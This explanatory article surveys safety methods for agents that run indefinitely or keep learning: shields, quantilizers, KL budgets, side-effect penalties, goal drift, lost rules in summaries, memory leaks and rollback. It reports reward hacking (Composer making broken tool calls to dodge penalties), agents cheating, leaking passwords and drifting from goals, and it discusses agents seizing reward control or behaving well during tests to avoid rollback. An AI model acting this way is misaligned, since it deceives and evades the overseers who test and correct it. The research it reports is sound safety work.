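A bound on total risk covers an unending run, but the shield can exist only if some policy keeps that risk within the budget forever. If even the safest action always carries a one-in-a-million risk, no budget below 100% is enough.

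### Learning the shield's model

Both shields can work with a model learned from data. Brorholt and colleagues estimate a range for each probability and update the shield as the agent explores. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. Blocking it is safer, but may prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show the action is acceptable.

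Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collect samples in a simulator, then build the shield for the worst probabilities consistent with those samples. They tested it on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with coloured bombs and a simplified *Pacman*. The shield met its safety threshold throughout, but with few samples it was sometimes impossible to build, or so cautious that the agent earned little reward. Shields that used a single best estimate of each probability often missed the threshold when samples were scarce.

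Samples alone can't justify a budget for an unending run. If a simulated courier takes an action 20,000 times without falling into the canal, the owner can conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk of a fall is below about 0.015% each time. At that risk per step, the chance of a fall within 10,000 steps would still be 78%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues deal with this by assuming either that the designer knows which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.1%, then 20,000 trials without a fall are strong evidence that the action can't cause one.

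Their 95% confidence applies once, to the whole model, so it doesn't weaken as the run gets longer, but it does depend on the environment staying the same. Once the courier's tyres wear down, its old samples no longer match how it drives. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a shield that infers such hidden changes during the run. But its theory bounds the average rate of cost, not the total, and it needs a dataset collected beforehand.

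### Staying safe while the task changes

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must obey a safety limit while they adapt. In one test, a simulated cheetah had to run without exceeding about 3.2 metres per second, and the researchers removed or restored one of its legs every million steps. In another, a robot arm had to do a series of household tasks without knocking over a mug of coffee.

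An agent trained with CPO, a standard algorithm for constrained problems, knocked over a mug more often when its task changed from turning a tap to pressing a button, although the rule against knocking it over stayed the same. Violations jumped again when the button task returned later, apparently because the agent had forgotten how to do it safely.

Coursey and colleagues' method, Safe EWC, subtracts costs from the reward and discourages changes to the parts of the neural network that mattered most in earlier tasks. With the cheetah, its total cost was about 390, compared with about 7,400 for PPO, a common algorithm that ignores costs, but its reward was about a fifth lower. With the robot arm, it avoided the jump in violations but completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO.

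These experiments simplify the continual problem by making the changes abrupt and letting the agent know when each one happens. Safe EWC needs this information because, at the end of each task, it has to decide which parts of the network to protect. A courier whose brakes wear out over several months gets no such signal. The penalty for changing the network also grows with the number of past tasks, so it would keep growing in an endless series. Coursey and colleagues say that this growth makes it harder to balance reward, memory and safety.

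The safety limits in this work are also soft, meaning the agent should respect them on average. Coursey and colleagues leave open how an agent could keep learning under a limit it must never break. They expect this to require some way to ensure the agent never forgets how to behave safely.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A cost limit covers only the harms that the designer has thought to count. An alternative is to keep the agent's behaviour close to that of people who avoid harm for reasons nobody has written down. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the AI safety research institute MIRI, introduces one such proposal, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. The announcement illustrates the problem with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

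A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human driver might take. It ranks these actions by expected reward, takes the best fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. With q = 0.1, it chooses among the best 10% of what the driver might do, and no action becomes more than 1/q = 10 times as likely as it was for the driver. The quantilizer's choice therefore causes, on average, at most ten times as much harm as the driver's would.

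This bound covers one choice. Over n separate choices, a particular sequence of actions can become up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely. Suppose a disaster requires six steps in a row, and the driver takes each one 10% of the time, independently of the others. The driver would carry out the whole sequence once in a million attempts on average. If each step has the highest expected reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes all six with certainty.

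The problem doesn't arise if the harm from each choice is independent of the others. The expected total is then at most ten times the driver's, however many choices there are. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalizes quantilization from repeated games with independent costs to environments where the state carries over. It uses a penalty term in the reward and covers endless runs with discounting. But the harm from one of a courier's choices often depends on the others. Blocking either of a building's two exits may be harmless, but blocking both is dangerous in a fire.

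### A budget for departing from the policy

Developers of language models commonly limit departures with a measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an agent's policy π and a trusted policy β, it is

KL(π‖β) = E[ln(π(actions)/β(actions))]

where the average is over what the agent does. It measures how much evidence an observer would expect to gather that the agent, and not the trusted policy, was choosing the actions. The unit is the nat. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 uses ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, per choice, so the six steps in the example use 13.8.

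To guarantee an event that the trusted policy would cause once in a million runs, an agent needs a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from that policy. A limit of 0.01 nats per step allows that much after 1,382 steps. A limit on the whole run doesn't grow with the number of steps, but it has to be very tight. With a whole-run limit of 5 nats, an agent can still raise the probability of the same event from one in a million to about 41%, and with 0.1 nats it can raise it to about 1.2%.

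Only an impossible event stays impossible on any finite budget, because the formula requires an infinite budget to make it possible. The limit also leaves the trusted policy's own risks in place, so they add up over the run as a fallible mentor's do.

### When the trusted policy is an imitation

In practice, the agent usually stays close to a model that has learned to predict people, not to the people themselves. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such an agent can still do things people would never do. Suppose human drivers never turn onto a certain path, but their imitator is unsure and gives the turn a 0.5% probability at each chance. An agent that copies the imitator exactly uses none of its deviation budget, yet after 1,000 chances it has almost certainly taken the path.

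Cohen and colleagues treat the agent's life as one long episode with a single KL budget. Their idealized imitator considers every computable model of how the humans behave and gives more weight to models with shorter programs. As in Cohen and Hutter's proof, each model has a twin that agrees with it until some new event occurs, such as the first snowfall, so earlier evidence can't rule the twin out. The twin in that proof made the agent cautious, but this one predicts that after the snowfall the humans will take actions that earn almost the maximum reward. The agent can then take those actions while using little of its KL budget.

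The twin's program is longer than the original because it has to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good policy. If this takes 20 extra bits, the twin gets about a millionth of the original's weight. The agent can wait for the snow and then follow the near-optimal policy with a deviation of about 14 nats. This deviation doesn't depend on how long the run continues afterwards, or on whether any human would ever behave that way. This matters because Cohen and colleagues are concerned with agents that would have to take control of the reward process to get near-maximal reward.

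More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that the imitator hasn't seen. Once the imitator has seen snow, for example, the agent has to wait for something more unusual. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The budget a designer can safely allow therefore rises extremely slowly, and an agent that runs longer meets more new events.

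They also find that limiting total variation distance, another common measure, works worse than limiting KL divergence. Even if the trusted policy is perfect, only actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely under that limit.

### The silent teacher

Nobody can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, a language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral playing the student. The agent earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone, but its total KL divergence from Mixtral's own version of the teacher had to stay within a limit.

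With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so the agent used much of its budget at the start to establish a pattern of mutual silence. After that, Mixtral itself would predict silence, so continuing it used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did this less reliably. When another language model compared transcripts, it chose the original teacher over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

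A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that occurs once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond with repeated silence even that often, so the agent had probably moved further from people than from the model that imitates them.

Cohen and colleagues then made the conversations longer without raising the total budget, which reduced the permitted departure per word. Empty replies remained about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. A designer who checks only the average departure per step would see it fall as the run got longer, even as the agent kept behaving in a way the trusted policy never would. They recommend considering the total departure instead.

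The experiment shows that an agent can be penalised only once for a lasting change in its behaviour. The change here was a teacher becoming rude, which is not a catastrophe, and the experiment didn't test the claim that near-optimal policies tend to be simple.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator as a solution. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the humans gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. Any policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the real humans. With a suitable setting, there is at least, say, a 99% chance that this holds at every step of an unending run.

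This guarantee requires continued supervision. An earlier theorem shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum, so the requests become rare, but they may never stop. For example, if the probability at step t were 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the agent would still ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps. No one has yet found a practical approximation to this imitator.

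### Penalties for side effects

A designer can also penalize the agent for changing the world in ways its task doesn't require. Victoria Krakovna, Alexander Turner and their colleagues have developed such penalties, based on whether an action reduces what the agent could still reach or achieve. All such penalties need a baseline, a state of the world to compare with the one the agent has produced.

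The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the run began. In a short episode this works fairly well, since little else changes. Over a year, customers move house, shops close and the city repairs its roads. The courier would receive a penalty for all these changes, so it would have a reason to stop the repairs.

Comparing the world with what would have happened if the courier had done nothing since the start removes the penalty for other people's changes, but it requires predicting what would have happened. If the prediction for a street has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step, it is more likely than not to be wrong after 1,000 steps. By then the courier's many deliveries have also changed its customers' lives, so a comparison with a city where it never left the depot is of little use in judging whether its next action is harmful.

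This baseline can even reward the courier for undoing its own work. Suppose the courier's task is to rescue a parcel from a tram line, where a tram would have crushed it without the courier. After earning its reward, the courier can reduce its penalty by putting the parcel back on the line.

Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues use a stepwise baseline to deal with these problems. At each step, the result of the courier's action is compared with the result of doing nothing at that step, starting from the present state. This requires only a short prediction and doesn't depend on a distant starting point that could become irrelevant. The rescued parcel is part of the present state, so putting it back on the line counts as a new side effect.

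However, comparing only the next states misses delayed effects. If the courier leaves a gate open and a dog escapes fifty steps later, the gate is already open in both worlds being compared by then, so the dog escapes in both. The designer can extend both predictions, but they have to reach at least fifty steps ahead to include the escape. In a run without end, an effect can be delayed beyond any fixed number of steps.

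Doing nothing may also be the wrong baseline. If a courier travelling at full speed did nothing, it could crash, and the crash would then count as normal. Because the stepwise baseline includes whatever has already happened, it gives the courier no reason to repair a wall it has broken, and it may even penalize the repair as another change. The penalty for breaking the wall applies only once, so it has no effect on average reward.

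Finally, a limit on side effects at each step can permit a large change over time. Suppose the designer lets each crossing wear away at most 0.01% of a bridge's remaining strength. After 10,000 crossings, the bridge could have lost 63% of its strength without the courier exceeding the limit. To prevent this, the designer has to limit the total wear, which means comparing the bridge with its condition long ago and working out how much of the damage came from the courier and how much from the weather and other traffic.

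## What happens in language-model agents that remember or keep learning

An agent's own behaviour can also change gradually. Many language-model agents now keep notes from one job to the next, and developers update some models' weights, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output, based on users' reactions. Results from tests before release apply to such an agent only to the extent that it still resembles the version developers tested.

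### What counts as an episode

In simulated training, the end of an episode usually keeps the total finite, gives a fresh start, contains the effects of actions and provides a last step. AI Engineer's notes on a 2025 talk about training at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, describe the basic unit as a rollout, one attempt to answer a query through a series of actions. The model can make several attempts from the same starting state. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used eight attempts per task and capped each at 10 to 30 steps, depending on the kind of task.

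Which safety guarantees hold after release depends on where the system keeps what it has learned. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three places. The first is the context window, the text a model can take into account at once, which empties when a session ends. The second is an external store, such as a file of notes, which later sessions can read. The third is the model's weights.

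A task lasting days falls between the first two cases. Its history outgrows the context window, so the software periodically replaces it with a summary, which is called compaction. The agent continues from the summary and any files it has saved. Nothing in the environment resets at compaction, though it can look like a boundary.

| Setting | What carries over | What the boundary still does |
|---|---|---|
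| **Attempt in simulated training** | Only what training puts into the weights | All four jobs |
| **One conversation, no memory** | Effects on the user and the world | Gives the model a fresh start |
| **Task lasting days** | Summaries, files and effects on the world | Limits the total and provides a last step, if the task ends |
| **Sessions with saved notes** | Notes and effects on the world | Clears the context window, but not the notes |
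| **Weights updated in use** | New weights and effects on the world | Marks when the policy changes |

The effects of the agent's actions are contained only in simulated training. An email sent in a ten-minute conversation remains sent after the conversation ends, even if the model keeps no record of it. In the last row, the boundary between versions resets nothing, like the boundaries between the artificial episodes that Sukhija and colleagues use.

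### Holding on to a goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep to an assigned goal over a long run. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund and was told either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails from stakeholders then pushed it towards the other goal, without telling it to switch. The drift score was the drop in the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its assigned goal. If that share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2.

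All four models drifted. After 30 steps, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit. Telling agents that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal", and to ignore the other, significantly reduced drift in every case.

In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit first, as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, and return to that goal once the fund had met a target. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs, some of which had a first phase of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps. Agents were generally worse at selling the shares they should no longer hold than at buying the right new ones.

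History length does not seem to be the main cause of drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one message that repeated a single token to the same length, most drift scores fell sharply. When they kept the users' messages but filled the agent's replies with random text, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If the explanation is right, a new session helps by removing the pattern that a continuing run keeps adding to.

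Newer models do much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in models from 2025. They then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a long version of the goal-switching test, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps of taking over. Many of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old shares.

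In another test, the researchers had an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its main instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers usually did adopt it, as did the GPT and Gemini models. An owner whose agent has a long history may therefore need to start a new session for a correction to take effect.

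These experiments used ten or twenty runs per setting in a simple world with two opposed goals. Arike and colleagues note that agents on real projects can already produce millions of tokens. Evidence about agents' goals over weeks or months of continuous work is still missing.

### Rules that disappear from summaries

Another, simpler problem in long tasks is that a summary can leave out an instruction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet and don't submit work derived from the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The prompt for each summary included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

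On average, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries left out 0.51 of the three rules, and none left out all three, while GPT-5.3-Codex's left out 2.73. But agents had begun to cheat before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why the cheating started. An agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 coding sessions with real users. The next summary lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. If each later summary lost instructions about what to leave alone at the same rate, about 10% of them would remain after five summaries.

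A designer who looks only at task scores could miss this. Triggering compaction earlier or later made no measurable difference to performance for the two models with the largest context windows that compacted often enough to judge. The agents could reread their own files to see what they had built, but the rules were written only in the context. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) found a larger effect on performance with a different test, which compacts successful runs partway through and has a model finish the task. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 5, succeeded 68.5% of the time, and the average was 56.7%. Some failures may be due to chance, since an agent that completes a task once will not always complete it again.

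The software can preserve fixed rules by copying them word for word into the context after every summary. It has to do the same with instructions that a user adds during the run, so it must recognise them as instructions when they arrive.

### Notes that cause trouble later

Saved notes create the opposite risk, that an agent may remember something where it should not. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI office assistant at a medical practice that stores notes about one patient's diabetes treatment. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply. Nobody has attacked the system, and each note was reasonable when the agent saved it.

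Counting such violations over time is a misleading way to measure the effect of memory. In tests on an Enron employee's mailbox, violations accumulated both with and without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore kept the questions fixed and varied only the memory. Every 200 interactions, they copied the agent's notes and asked the same 40 questions without letting the agent save anything new. They counted a violation only if the same model answered safely without memory and the unsafe content could have come from the notes.

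For most of the eight memory designs, the violation rate rose as notes accumulated. Designs that searched widely through old material reached about 30–50% on the artificial medical and university data, while one that favoured recent messages stayed around 10–20%. Shuffling the order of past interactions did not remove the trend, so the amount of stored content seems to matter more than its order. The questions had already caused trouble in a pilot, so these rates don't show how often ordinary users would encounter a violation. Randomly chosen questions gave the same upward trend at lower rates.

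The same researchers tested agents that run on a user's computer and can read its files and passwords. They gave the agents 20 tasks and added as many as 20,000 tokens of harmless notes about routine programming work. In all seven combinations of model and software, the agents exposed passwords more often as the amount of notes increased, and no agent flagged the problem. With only 20 tasks, though, a rate of 10% means two failures.

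An agent's notes about a person's tastes can also affect unrelated decisions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a remembered preference, such as a wish to save money, changed the tool settings an agent chose where the preference did not apply. Across eight models, settings got worse in 38–83% of cases with such memories and in 5–12% with neutral ones. The researchers had refined their 105 scenarios to provoke the failure, so these figures also come from a stress test.

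### Training on people who use the system

Cursor already trains a coding model, Composer, on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from use of the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new version. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases it. In a comparison conducted on real users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

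Training on live use also taught Composer to avoid penalties. The system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. A broken call worked like a reset without a penalty, because the failure didn't count in training. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed both problems and changed the training. Their published measurements cover usefulness and speed, but not whether Composer's honesty or goals changed between versions.

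Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so training probably rewards fairly short-range behaviour. But each version's edits remain in codebases where users will judge later versions, much as in the game against one's past self. The company also expects future agents to work for hours between replies, which would make training depend on longer-range consequences.

Wang and colleagues updated a small model from conversations with three simulated users: a student who wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. It took about 10 sessions on average before the model's first reply reliably matched a user's preferences when all three shared one model, and about 15 when each had a separate one. The main results measure how fast the model adapted, not whether learning to disguise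 homework made it more deceptive in other work.

### The argument that goals may change after release

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 essay, describes three ways in which a released model might acquire new goals. The first is training on data that nobody has selected for safety. Before release, a developer can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add ones that reinforce good behaviour. After release, the model learns from whatever job it has, and some jobs have poor incentives. The essay compares this with people who become less honest about their time when their employer rewards billable hours, and cites the homework experiment as an early example in AI.

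A narrow incentive can also have unexpected effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that talked about goblins more often because developers had rewarded it for a "Nerdy" personality. More seriously, training a model on one kind of misbehaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated situations.

The second way is through reflection whose conclusions the agent keeps. An agent told to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these goals conflict, and may respond by putting one of them first. It may also treat several values as examples of a single, simpler one, as a utilitarian reduces many moral rules to the promotion of welfare. A chatbot without memory loses such a conclusion when the conversation ends, but an agent that saves it in its notes or weights can act on it in every later task.

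Critics reply that an agent can plan how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. The essay argues that planning already involves asking whether smaller goals along the way are worth pursuing. It concedes that agents might not ask this about their highest-level goals, but argues that some probably will, partly because developers may encourage them to. Anthropic, for example, says in its published principles for Claude that it hopes the model will examine its core values and come to endorse them.

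The third way is through shared memory. If many copies of a model read the same notes or receive the same weight updates, a goal that one copy acquires can reach the others. The researcher Alex Mallen argues that some goals are especially likely to spread, because an agent with the goal of long-term influence has a reason to pass that goal on to later copies. Such a goal would be a form of beyond-episode motivation. The three ways could also combine, with poor training data producing a goal, reflection broadening it and shared notes spreading it.

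The evidence for them is uneven. Composer's tricks show that training on live use can reward behaviour that developers didn't intend, but not that it creates a lasting harmful goal. The case for reflection relies mostly on analogies with human philosophers. In the closest experiment to shared memory, newer models were given the transcript of an agent that had drifted. Some continued the drift and others resisted, but the earlier agent wasn't trying to influence its successors.

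### Why tests before release cover less

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that evaluation relies heavily on the freezing, which ensures that the model tested is the one people will use. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, similarly warns that many methods for aligning and evaluating models assume a single base model that stays the same.

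Ideally, developers would test an agent after every change. That means about 1,750 rounds of tests a year if there is a new version every five hours, or a million rounds a day if a million users each have an agent that learns separately every day. Developers could instead test the agent before release with artificial memories, but according to the essay on continual learning, these probably would not reproduce the chains of events in months of real use. Removing dangerous material from the original training data also protects less if the agent can learn it later, perhaps from a malicious user who supplies it one piece at a time.

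Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators let copies of an agent learn from long simulated histories, pause the learning at intervals to test each copy, and use the results to predict how the deployed agent will change. Small differences between a test copy and the deployed agent may make these predictions wrong. If the gap grows by 10% with each update, it is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 updates. An agent may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and every simulated history might lead to a harmless one. Evaluators therefore cannot rule out a harmful pattern however many harmless runs they see, although a single harmful run would prove that one exists.

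Reinforcement learning methods such as shields and limits on average cost need a formal description of states and costs. Pacchiardi and colleagues judge that this requirement does not transfer cleanly to general-purpose models that keep learning.

### Bounded updates, readable notes and repeated training

The essay mainly recommends keeping updates bounded and readable. An update process is bounded if it can't take the agent arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested. The limit has to apply to the total change. Suppose a rule lets each new version score up to 0.1 percentage points lower on a safety test than the last. With an update every five hours, a score of 99% could fall to 49% in about 15 weeks (500 updates) without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the original release would prevent this.

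If the agent stores what it learns as ordinary text, people and monitoring software can read it and delete bad entries. Changes to weights are usually much harder to interpret. But text is also easier to copy, so an agent attempting to reproduce itself could pass on its notes without stealing any weights.

Developers could also repeat character training, which teaches a model a consistent set of values and manners. The essay describes how a model could receive a little of this training every day before returning to work. It expresses cautious optimism that better character training will make a model's values hard to override, even as its weights keep changing. Daily character training has not been tested over a long deployment.

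The essay gives other reasons for optimism. It says companies are somewhat unlikely to give the public access to agents whose updates are both unbounded and unreadable, although competition from freely available models could change that. If an agent's notes are readable, monitors could examine them as well as its actions and reasoning. Continual learning might let developers correct a mistake soon after it appears, and an honest agent could explain its past better if it remembered it.

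### What re-testing and rollback restore

With periodic re-testing, guarantees for fixed policies can apply again if developers freeze the agent, test it and leave it frozen until the next test. If the agent keeps learning between tests, each result strictly covers only the version tested. With an update every five hours and a full test every week, more than 30 versions would go into use between tests.

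A gate that blocks failed updates can also block useful ones. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026), which studies robots and other physical agents, notes that a gate that rejects every update lets no harmful ones through, but the agent makes no progress. Developers therefore need to count the useful updates that the gate rejects as well as the harmful ones it accepts.

When an agent fails a test, developers can roll it back to an earlier version. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest automatic triggers that pause or reverse learning when an agent's behaviour becomes hard to predict. An ordinary reset restores the environment, but a rollback restores only the agent, so it does not limit the effects of what the agent has already done.

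A rollback has to cover everything that carries information forward, even if the aim is only to restore the agent. That includes the weights, the agent's notes and any copies of those notes it has left in a shared folder. The restored version also returns to the same users and incentives, so it may learn the same behaviour again unless developers correct the rewards or the data. An agent that acts to protect its current goals would also have a reason to behave well during the test, to avoid a rollback.

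Rolling an agent back to an earlier version leaves any damage outside the agent in place. If the agent has revealed a password, the owner still has to change it. Messages it sent to customers stay in their inboxes, and other programs may already depend on its faulty code. The longer the interval between tests, the more damage can build up before anyone decides to roll back.
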